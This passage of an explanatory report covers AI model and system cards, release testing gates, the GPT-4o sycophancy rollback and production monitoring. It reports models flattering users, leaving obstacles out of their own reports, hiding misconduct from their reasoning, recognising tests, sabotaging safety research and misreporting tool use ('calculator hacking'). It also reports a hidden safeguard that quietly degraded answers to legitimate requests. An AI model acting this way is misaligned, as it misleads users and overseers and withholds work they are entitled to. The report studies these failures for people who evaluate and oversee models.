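A retailer that wanted to know whether customers had agreed to the use of their chats would need a *datasheet*, which records why a dataset was collected, what it contains, how it was cleaned and who maintains it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, borrowing the idea from the electronics industry. AI Usage Cards' *AI Documentation Frameworks Compared* lists eight formats besides datasheets and model cards, including IBM's FactSheets, which describe an AI service and its supply chain.

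A *system card* documents a model as released, including its safeguards and safety tests, and should explain why the provider considers the whole system fit for release. A model card can't do this, because one model can go into several systems. For example, Anthropic released the same model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in September 2026. According to their *System Card* (2026), the generally available Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A biology company choosing Fable needs to know about those safeguards as well as the model's score on a biology test.

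One system can also contain several models. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026), an essay from the AI Research Center, gives the example of GPT-5, which combined a fast model, a reasoning model, smaller fallback versions and a router that chose among them. OpenAI's card focused on particular models within that system. The essay also notes that "system card" has no fixed meaning. Some organisations use the term for documents about an application's architecture, and others for documents about the tests and safeguards behind a model's release. Google and xAI call their release documents model cards, although these also cover safety tests.

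The essay argues for a third document, the evaluation report, in addition to the model card and system card, so that readers can retrace how somebody arrived at a result. A claim of 82% accuracy means little without the dataset version, the wording of the prompts, the scoring method, the model's settings and the date. Three documents take more work to maintain than one, and the essay accepts a single publication as long as readers can still tell which claims concern the model, which concern the system and which test supports each.

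### OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model. The card opens with seven findings on safety. Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, so OpenAI strengthened its safeguards. Compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra better resists attempts to bypass its rules and more often stays within the scope of its task. But it is less likely to reveal misconduct in its written reasoning, so people who read that reasoning to supervise it will miss more.

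The space the card gives each topic reflects its purpose. According to the first edition's contents list, OpenAI gives about fifty pages to alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend) and to how well people can monitor the model. Hallucinations, the false statements that cause the most trouble for an ordinary customer-service product, get about one page. None of the first nine chapters is devoted to intended or excluded uses. The training chapter describes the data in one sentence, which says that OpenAI used diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. The breakdown by group is the part of the 2018 proposal that survives best, at least in one respect, since OpenAI reports separate results for users under 18 in six areas, including self-harm and eating disorders.

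Many of the card's scores can't be used to predict how the model will behave in use. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark from difficult conversations in which earlier models had responded poorly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. It also ran these tests without its products' safeguards, so the results describe only the model. In a simulation on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That ratio is a reason to prefer Astra to Sol, but a company deciding how closely to supervise Astra would need the actual rate.

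Other results lead more directly to a decision, such as those on indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a web page or email that the agent will read. OpenAI reports that resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which reduces failures from about 38 to about 2 per 1,000 attempts. A company whose agent reads strangers' emails might still require a person to approve payments, since an attacker may need only two successes. As in pass^k, OpenAI counts the model as successful against attacks that unfold over a conversation only if it withstands all n attempts.

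The change log is worth reading as closely as the results. On 9 September OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of the alignment tests, noting that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, because it had misconfigured the earlier tests. A health company that had copied the original figures into its risk assessment would have relied on wrong numbers for 19 days, and would still be relying on them if nobody had checked the page again.

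OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November and covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Deployers can therefore check the result of a task, such as the booking in the database, instead of trusting the agent's summary. After the models became less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's rules), OpenAI also made them refuse more readily in high-risk areas, so companies working in those areas have reason to retest whether the models still answer legitimate requests.

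GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz commends OpenAI for reporting several of the unwelcome findings plainly, but argues that this recognition makes steady scores a bad sign, because tests mislead more as models learn to recognise them. If he is right, deployers should give more weight to results from real use than to any card. The intended uses appear in OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work, a much less precise guide than a limit of 100 tokens.

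### How complete published documentation is

OpenAI's long cards are unusual. Most models come from smaller developers, who typically publish on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards in *What's documented in AI?* (2024), the largest early survey of the platform's documentation. Developers were least likely to fill in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, and deployers need the last two most. The researchers also found that cards had a moderate effect on model downloads, so developers had some incentive to write them.

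A smaller, more recent study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), collected the section headings from 100 Hugging Face cards and from the documentation of five leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. It found 947 different headings. Usage information alone appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight. A buyer or a program comparing the excluded uses of ten models therefore can't look up the same heading in each document.

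Of the 100 Hugging Face cards, more than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and some evaluation metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, and about 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses, often in general terms. The high figure for evaluation doesn't prove that developers have improved since Liang and colleagues' survey, because Mamirov and colleagues picked a small sample to cover a variety of models.

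They then built an automatic scorecard for 50 models. It has eight sections with fixed weights:

| Section | Weight |
|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25% |
| Critical risk (weapons, cyberattacks, child safety and others) | 20% |
| Model details | 15% |
| Training data | 15% |
| Intended use | 10% |
| Inputs and outputs | 6% |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5% |
| Risk mitigations | 4% |

For each item within a section, software searches the web for public documents about the model. Three language models read the results and independently label the information as detailed, only mentioned or absent, and the majority label is used. The whole process cost less than $3. It is hard to reproduce exactly from the paper because the researchers refer to 23 items but list 36 in the scoring table, and they don't explain how many points an item earns if it is only mentioned.

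xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta scored around 80%, and smaller providers between 40% and 65%. The largest losses came from deception (148 points across all models), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each of these items is worth four points, so 50 models could earn at most 200 on each. On that basis the models lost about three quarters of the available points for deception and three fifths for hallucinations.

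A high score on the Atlas shows that a provider has written about many subjects, but not that what it wrote is true. The researchers also don't report checking the language models' labels against human readers' judgements. OpenAI is missing from the group at 80%, although GPT-5 had the most extensive safety-evaluation sections of the five leading models reviewed in the same paper. Averaging GPT-5 with OpenAI's other models may explain this.

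The choice of items matters more to someone who depends on a product. The scorecard gives five points to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, three to excluded uses, and none to how often the model completes its tasks or gives the same answer twice. A provider could therefore get full marks without publishing anything about that kind of reliability. The weights suit a regulator worried about catastrophic misuse better than they suit the buyer of a refund assistant.

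The Atlas deliberately covers only public information. It was modeled on two sources. One was the May 2024 edition of Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which relied on information that developers supplied directly. This approach gives assessors more information but requires developers' cooperation. The other was the EU AI Act's list of required technical documentation, much of which goes to authorities rather than customers.

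### Whether outsiders can check a card

Providers write their own cards, choose most of the tests and decide which results come first. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined how Anthropic had used that freedom by comparing its June 2026 card with four of its earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises their comparison.

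Their main complaint is that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on internal test software, others on very large computing budgets or on settings that paying customers can't select. They found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. They judged that Anthropic disclosed more than either company about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, where a model has seen test questions in training. But Anthropic had also stopped disclosing some details about contamination that its earlier cards included.

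The researchers also object to the card's emphasis. The UK's AI safety institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this finding, but under what Simula calls a reassuring headline. The objection has some merit, since OpenAI listed Astra's decline in monitorability among its seven main findings and Anthropic could have given its finding similar prominence. But Simula's summary gives the ratio without the underlying rates, and if the behavior was very rare in older versions, it may still be rare in Mythos 5. The researchers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

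A further criticism concerns a safeguard Anthropic used to limit Claude's effectiveness on requests about building advanced language models. According to a passage of the card quoted in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion, users would not be able to see this happening. An engineer with a legitimate request could have received a poorer answer with no way of knowing that it was deliberate. Anthropic changed the safeguard within days. In the 11 June revision log of its *System Card* (2026) for the two models, published two days after the card itself, Anthropic calls the original design the safeguard's "initial version". It says the new version hands such requests to one of its Opus models. The change came before Simula's article, but Simula's summary doesn't mention it.

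Both sides of the argument over self-description can cite this episode. Sceptics argue that a card contains only what its author is willing to disclose, and the AI Research Center's essay likewise calls it a disclosure rather than a certification. Defenders can point out that outsiders were able to object to the hidden safeguard because Anthropic had described it in writing, and that Simula's researchers knew of the sevenfold increase only because the card contained it. When a provider puts a claim in a dated document, others can quote it, test it and notice when it changes.

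Some claims are easier to check than others. Anyone with enough money can rerun a public benchmark on a named version with published settings, and such reruns do turn up discrepancies. The AI Research Center's essay cites Stanford's HELM Capabilities project, which found that scores from providers, benchmark makers and independent leaderboards could differ substantially or conflict. Outsiders cannot rerun a private benchmark. Tests by outside bodies fall in between. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes work by the UK institute, Apollo Research and the security company Gray Swan, but readers still see it in a document that OpenAI edits.

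Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of a security test could help attackers. The provider can still disclose that it ran a test, why it is withholding the result and who has seen the result. Without that disclosure, readers can't tell whether the provider is withholding a bad result or never ran the test.

On balance, the evidence suggests that cards are worth publishing but that readers should distrust their headline claims. The corrections by Anthropic and OpenAI show that cards can improve after publication, but neither company's log is an independent check of the results. A deployer can run a limited check by choosing the one or two claims its product depends on and repeating the test on a few hundred of its own requests.

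### How a card goes out of date

A card describes a product at one moment, so even an accurate card can become wrong. The simplest way this happens is that a provider puts a different version of the model behind the same product name. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. It published the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), with safety results for the change, on 27 October. For those 24 days, the published card described an older version than the one people were using. The newer version gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards, but a card would lag behind a harmful change in the same way.

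A deployer's own changes can make other records out of date. If the retailer using ParcelReply gives it web access, the model card remains accurate, but the retailer's record of the assembled system becomes wrong.

Servers are harder to see from outside. A language model scores possible next tokens and picks among them, and the rounding of those scores can vary with the hardware and the number of requests processed together. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer then differs. Most of these differences are harmless, but a provider that moves a model to new machines has changed the combination of model and hardware that was tested, even though the model's name and version stay the same.

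Providers publish updates, but a deployer has to piece them together. OpenAI documented GPT-6 Luna in an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card on 22 September 2026. A separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026), followed on 7 October, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists another addendum for an update of 29 October. OpenAI also cautions that when a card includes an older model for comparison, the scores may come from a later version than the one it launched, so two cards can give different scores for what looks like the same model.

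Mamirov and colleagues claim that major updates rarely lead to changes in documentation, but their study can't confirm this because they examined each document at only one point in time. OpenAI's addenda are a counterexample, though OpenAI has far more staff for this work than most companies.

### Records for a product in use

Because the provider can't know how each customer has configured its model, the deployer needs records of its own. The most important is a *version register*, a dated list of every change to the parts that affect answers. For the ParcelReply retailer it might look like this:

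| Date (2026) | Reason for change | Model | Prompt | Policy documents | Reasoning setting | Tests rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October | Launch | 2.1 | 7 | September | Medium | All |
| 20 October | New refund policy | 2.1 | 7 | October | Medium | Refund requests |
| 3 November | Shorter replies | 2.1 | 8 | October | Medium | None |
| 10 November | Lower cost | 2.1 | 8 | October | Low | Delivery questions, once each |

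Suppose customers start complaining on 5 November that the assistant leaves out exceptions to the refund policy. The model hasn't changed since the launch, and the refund tests passed after the new policy came in. So the prompt of 3 November is the most likely cause, and the team can go back to prompt 7 while keeping the October policy. Without the register, they might spend days questioning the provider about a model that was working as before.

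The risk in the last row hasn't yet caused a complaint. On Kelly and colleagues' exam, a low reasoning setting reduced GPT-6.2 Astra's consistency far more than its single-try accuracy, and asking each delivery question once would probably miss such a drop.

The register should contain the exact model version, because a label such as "latest" can refer to a different version next week. Logs of individual requests should also record which model answered, where the provider discloses this. For example, under Anthropic's revised safeguard, an Opus model could answer a request sent to Fable 5.

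People outside the team read *release notes* to learn what has changed. "Various improvements" doesn't help them, and OpenAI admitted in 2025 that its notes on ChatGPT updates had given too little detail. Shop staff reading a useful note for 3 November would learn that replies are now shorter and link to the full refund policy instead of listing its exceptions. They would then know what to look for when a customer complains.

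A list of known limitations keeps the team from rediscovering the same fault. Each entry needs a date, a workaround and a condition for removing the entry. For example, staff might handle Spanish refund requests until a new version resolves at least 90% of 300 test requests. Entries without such a condition tend to stay long after they stop being true, and people then stop reading the list.

Each record also needs a named owner who keeps it up to date and has the authority to take the product offline. The AI Research Center's essay recommends an owner, a date and a revision history for every card and evaluation report. When one record changes, the owner should check the others, because a new prompt, for example, may mean that some test results no longer apply.

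Finally, the records should include the model's retirement date and a substitute that the team has already tested. Providers withdraw old versions, and sometimes a model disappears with little warning. In 2026 a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both down for every customer in response. A deployer without a tested substitute would have had to either suspend its service or put an untested model in front of customers.

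## Why does testing before release miss faults that users then find?

A new version of an AI product usually goes through several tests before everyone gets it. Engineers call these tests *gates* because a bad enough result should stop the release. Faults still get through, sometimes because a test has too few cases to detect them and sometimes because nobody thought to test for them. Users may even prefer the faulty version when they try it.

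### The gates in order

Teams differ in the details, but the usual order runs from tests that involve no users to a release that reaches all of them.

| Gate | What happens | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | The team runs the new version on a fixed set of inputs and scores the results | Declines in anything the set covers | Faults outside the set |
| Expert trials | Staff who know the product well try it out | Odd tone or poor judgement that is hard to score | Rare faults |
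| Safety tests | Testers request dangerous content and raise high-stakes subjects such as suicide | Known kinds of serious harm | Harm that arises in ordinary conversations |
| A/B test | Some live users get the new version and others the old one, and the team compares their ratings and behaviour | Small average differences in what users do | Slow effects, and faults that users like or don't notice |
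| Canary release | A small share of users get the new version first | Crashes, overload and other faults that show up quickly | Faults that trigger no alarm |
| Full release | Everyone gets the new version | Very rare faults | Faults that nobody reports or looks for |

A/B tests and canary releases both expose a small group of users to the new version. An A/B test is meant to show which version is better, but Anthropic notes that it can take days or weeks to give a clear result and reveals little about why a measure changed. A canary release limits the damage if the new version is broken, and a team can end it as soon as errors rise.

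A test set would also probably miss rare faults that occur in real traffic. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a set of 2,000 test conversations has an 18% chance of including an example. A canary release with 100,000 conversations would include about ten examples, though someone would still have to recognise them.

Anthropic compares the checks to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but the next may stop a fault that gets through. This works only if the holes are in different places. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in April 2025, several checks missed the same fault.

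### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI refined the model partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these signals included whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it.

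For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

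Changes that pass testing separately can still cause a fault together if the fault appears only beyond some threshold. Suppose a model becomes noticeably sycophantic once its main reward signal carries less than half of the total weight. The signal starts at 60%, and each of three changes takes away five percentage points. Any one change leaves it at 55%, but all three leave it at 45%, so only a test of the combined version can reveal the problem.

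OpenAI tested the combined version. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test liked it. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported that OpenAI had tried a handful of candidates on live users. Users preferred the responses from the winner, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back daily.

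Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but published accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation among its release tests, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI therefore had no score to support the testers' impressions against the favourable numbers, and it decided to launch.

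OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the effect. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

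The rollback didn't remove all the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, GG, was also too sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because reverting to an older one would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Willison (2025) argues in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, that the company's biggest mistake was to trust evaluations and A/B tests over its expert testers. OpenAI also calls the launch the wrong decision. But testers often have vague doubts about a new version, and a company that stopped a release for every one would release very little. A more workable rule would be to design a test for the doubt before deciding whether to release. In this case, staff could have given the old and new versions a few hundred bad ideas and compared how often each praised them.

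### Why approval is a poor measure

OpenAI used ratings both to train the model and to judge it. If training teaches a model to please people at the expense of honesty, that fault will raise its score on a test of how pleased they are. The A/B test was therefore a weak check on this change, however many users took part.

Experiments support this explanation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. After eight rounds, those who had used the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer comparing the two models in an A/B test based on ratings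 or return visits would therefore have picked the sycophantic one.

The participants answered immediately after the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would still have preferred that model a month later. OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. This may partly explain why users approved of the update in testing and complained about it days later. The complaints also came from people who felt strongly enough to write, while an A/B test averages over everyone.

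Approval can also mislead when users don't notice a mistake. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a language model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of those failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, and only 12% were plainly visible. Many users had sent just one message, so they had no occasion to object, but even in longer conversations half of the failures were invisible. When the researchers had 2026 models answer a sample of the same requests, failures were much rarer, but the vast majority were still invisible.

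The percentages depend on how a model labelled the data, and the published agreement figures compare its labels with another model's rather than with people's. Still, users can't use a thumbs-down button to report a mistake they believe is correct.

### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI promised several changes after the rollback. Most of the evidence on whether it made them comes from its own documents, mainly the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The only sign that it kept one of the promises, early access for volunteers, is a report by the website TestingCatalog.

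| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | Kept for GPT-5, released in August 2025 |
| Broaden offline evaluations | Kept at least in part: new test sets in October 2025 included one on emotional reliance |
| Improve A/B tests | Kept at least in part: early tests of GPT-5 measured sycophancy directly |
| Let problems such as hallucination, deception and personality block a launch | Unclear from outside |
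| Give more weight to expert testers | Unclear from outside |
| Offer an opt-in "alpha" phase to volunteers | A list of alpha models appeared briefly in ChatGPT in September 2025, apparently by accident |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Patchy: safety results for the update of 3 October 2025 came 24 days later |
| Let users choose among several personalities | Kept |

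The sycophancy tests are the best-documented improvement. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also checked a random sample of responses and found sycophancy was 69% less common in responses to free users and 75% less common in responses to paying users. Unlike ratings, these tests can detect when a version has become worse in a way users enjoy.

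It is harder to know whether a bad result would now stop a launch. The same card reports that GPT-5's main model did worse than GPT-4o on tests involving threatening hate speech, and that the difference was statistically significant. OpenAI released the model and said it would follow up with improvements. That may have been reasonable given the gains elsewhere, but it shows that a measured decline does not automatically block a release.

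The commercial pressure has also remained. Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with people. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Faults that no evaluation names

The choice of personalities led to a new fault. One option, "Nerdy", came with a reward signal for playful language, and this signal tended to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's responses after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses and two thirds of the mentions of "goblin", but the habit also spread to conversations in which users had not selected that personality.

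None of OpenAI's evaluations counted how often its model mentioned goblins, so the habit didn't lower any score. The company started looking into the model's verbal habits after users complained that it was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the goblins asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested that model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the company added an instruction to suppress them.

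A stray goblin is harmless, but as with the GPT-4o update, a reward signal had an unintended effect that the release tests did not measure. A team can now write a test for this fault, but that test won't help catch the next fault that nobody has anticipated.

One way to look for faults that nobody has named yet is to replay real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last response and having the new model write another. Software then searches the new responses for known and new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and concluded that it would have revealed "calculator hacking" before GPT-5.1 came out. The model had been using its browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search.

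*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that the replays correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where its rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests on difficult conversations were right in 7 of the 13. But overall, the rates the replays predicted for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that its predecessor's rates would continue. The worst prediction underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulated tools differed from the real ones.

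Another advantage of replays is that a model can hardly distinguish them from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of the traditional evaluations. But the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and it can't show how a conversation would have developed because it covers only the next response. It also doesn't determine what counts as misbehaviour. Replays of GPT-4o's conversations would have contained plenty of flattery, but somebody would still have had to decide that this was a reason not to launch.

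### How many cases a gate needs

A test for the right fault can still be too small. Suppose the old version succeeds at 80% of tasks and the new one at 77%, a realistic decline given that Anthropic once found a 3% drop in its coding agent, Claude Code. The team accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the versions are equally good (the *significance level*) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (the *power*). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the number of cases. For pass-or-fail results, with one attempt per case and different cases for each version, it becomes

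n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance level and power. The terms in square brackets are the variances of the two versions' results, 0.16 and 0.1771. Dividing by 0.03² gives about 2,940 independent cases per version. With only 200 per version, the team would miss the fall almost nine times in ten, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence that a new version is as good as the old one.

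Halving the size of a decline roughly quadruples the number of test cases needed to detect it. Detecting a fall from 80% to 79% takes about 25,600 cases per version. A test with 3,000 cases would catch a fall of that size only about one time in six, so a product could lose one point in each of five releases and each loss would probably be missed. Comparing the latest version with the one from five releases earlier would help, because detecting the total fall from 80% to 75% takes only about 1,100 cases per version.

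Running both versions on the same cases also reduces the number. With separate cases, one version may do worse simply because it happened to get harder tasks. With shared cases, both face the same tasks and this source of chance largely cancels out. Mathematically, the variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and the covariance is positive when the versions tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that this variance is usually close to p(1 − p), about half of what it would be without pairing. Here that is 0.16, which reduces the requirement to about 1,400 shared cases.

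Suppose the team runs both versions on 1,000 shared cases. Both pass 705 and both fail 135. The old version alone passes 95, and the new version alone passes 65. McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists for paired pass-or-fail results, uses only the 160 cases where the versions differ. It gives (95 − 65)² / 160 = 5.6, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The same pass rates, 80% and 77%, would not have differed significantly if they had come from two separate sets of 1,000 cases.

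Asking each question several times also helps because it averages out the randomness in a model's answers. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. But closely related questions add less information than unrelated ones. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true margin of error was about three times the margin calculated by treating the questions as independent.

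Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 test tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to a product tend to have large effects. With 50 separate cases per version, a team can reliably detect a fall in the pass rate from 80% to about 55%. A test of this size can catch a broken prompt, but a mature product can become noticeably worse without failing it.

Adding more measures makes false alarms more likely. A team that checks 20 independent measures at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even when nothing has changed. Statistical corrections reduce this risk and can change the conclusions considerably. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, applied one to a public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant. Corrections also make real declines harder to detect,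 so a team should decide beforehand which few measures can block a release.

### What can be learned only from use

OpenAI also concluded from the GPT-4o incident that evaluations won't catch everything and that real use helps it find subtle problems. One reason is that people change what they use a product for. OpenAI says that by spring 2025 many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier. Tests based on older conversations would have given such requests too little weight.

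Companies that build on other providers' models have had similar experiences. In *Turning Fails into Features* (2025), Wilinski and Balocco, two engineers at the automation company Zapier, describe customers without technical training who build their own agents. Zapier can't write tests in advance for every business process these customers might invent. The engineers warn that narrow evaluations can mislead a team choosing a model, and they leave the final decision to real users.

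The argument is sound for faults that emerge over weeks of use or depend on how people adapt to a new version. It is a poor excuse for the GPT-4o update, since OpenAI's testers had sensed the problem before launch. The argument also supports a gradual release more than a fast one. OpenAI rolled the update out to all users in about a day, and needed two more days to recognise the fault.

Faults that a company discovers only through use can also seriously harm people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The April update was live for only a few days, so it can't account for all of these cases. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of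 psychological distress.

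## How is a fault noticed once the product is in use?

Operators can learn of a fault from error counts and delays, changes in what users send, tests run on the live service, automatic grading of real answers, and complaints. A fault that affects a small share of requests can still go undiagnosed for weeks, as one did at Anthropic in August 2025.

### What a team can watch

Errors and delays are the easiest to measure. Software counts failed requests, records how long the others take, and alerts an engineer when either figure crosses a limit. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, describe a Microsoft monitor that raises an alert when more than 4% of a service's calls fail over an hour. One of its alerts listed the individual failures, and engineers saw from the list that some security keys had expired. A lower limit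 would catch smaller faults but raise more false alarms, and it would still miss fluent wrong answers, which don't count as failed requests.

A team can also compare this week's requests with those from an earlier period. A retailer might find that its assistant now gets twice as many questions in Spanish. Such a shift is a reason to run more tests, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong, since the assistant may handle the new questions well. Answers can also get worse while the questions stay the same.

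Evaluations on the live service send a set of questions with known answers through the servers that customers use. They can reveal a broken server that a laboratory test would never reach, but they cover only the questions in the set. In automatic grading, a second model scores a sample of the answers given to customers, so the grading covers what people really ask. There is usually no answer key, so the score is only the second model's estimate.

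Complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. They tend to arrive late and seldom identify the cause, but operators of AI services rely on them heavily. Chen and colleagues studied Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. Customers and engineers, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. For generative AI, 11.0% of the monitors' alerts were false alarms, compared with 6.6% of people's reports. Among the serious incidents, 14.5% involved bad or wrongly filtered output from a service that returned no error.

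Engineers resolved incidents faster when monitors caught them. Part of the difference between the AI services and the others may have been temporary, because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many used monitors adapted from other products. The records come from one company and end in early 2024, and people's share of the reports may have fallen since.

### From an alert to a cause

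Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed what researchers and practitioners have written about monitoring in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*. They searched four academic databases, a preprint server and Google, and retrieved 7,186 items. Two of the researchers screened these for sources about systems in real use and kept 60. The team found 34 more by following citations. Of the 94 sources, 37 were academic publications and 39 were websites for monitoring tools.

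The review divides monitoring into six stages: defining what to watch, observing it, detecting problems, notifying someone, analysing the cause, and responding. Software mostly handles detection and alerts, while people still do much of the work of setting up monitors and investigating problems. Finding the root cause was the most common difficulty, reported in 31 sources. Unclear responsibilities and missing skills came next, with 30.

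Diagnosis is hard partly because most tools cover only part of a system. The review distinguishes five layers: data preparation, the model, an agent's steps, the servers, and the application with its business results. None of the 94 sources covered all five, and only eight covered four. If bad answers increase and the tool monitors only the model, an engineer has to look elsewhere for evidence of a server fault.

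A team that knows the cause of a fault must still choose a response. The automated responses in the review mainly blocked output that broke a rule or retrained the model, and neither would help with a request that went to the wrong server. Naveed and colleagues propose a catalogue that matches each diagnosed cause with suitable actions, such as rerouting traffic or switching to another model. Software would first recommend these actions, and would carry them out on its own only after they had proved correct. At workshops the US standards agency NIST held in 2025, one participant raised a similar concern, saying it was unclear what the plan was once somebody had detected an anomaly (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*).

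The review's counts show what people publish about monitoring, which may differ from what engineers do. Of the 78 sources that presented a tool or method, 45 included no formal evaluation and only nine included a test in live use. But vendors have reason to advertise everything their tools can do, and even they offer much less for diagnosis and response than for detection, which suggests the gap is real.

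### Three faults in Claude

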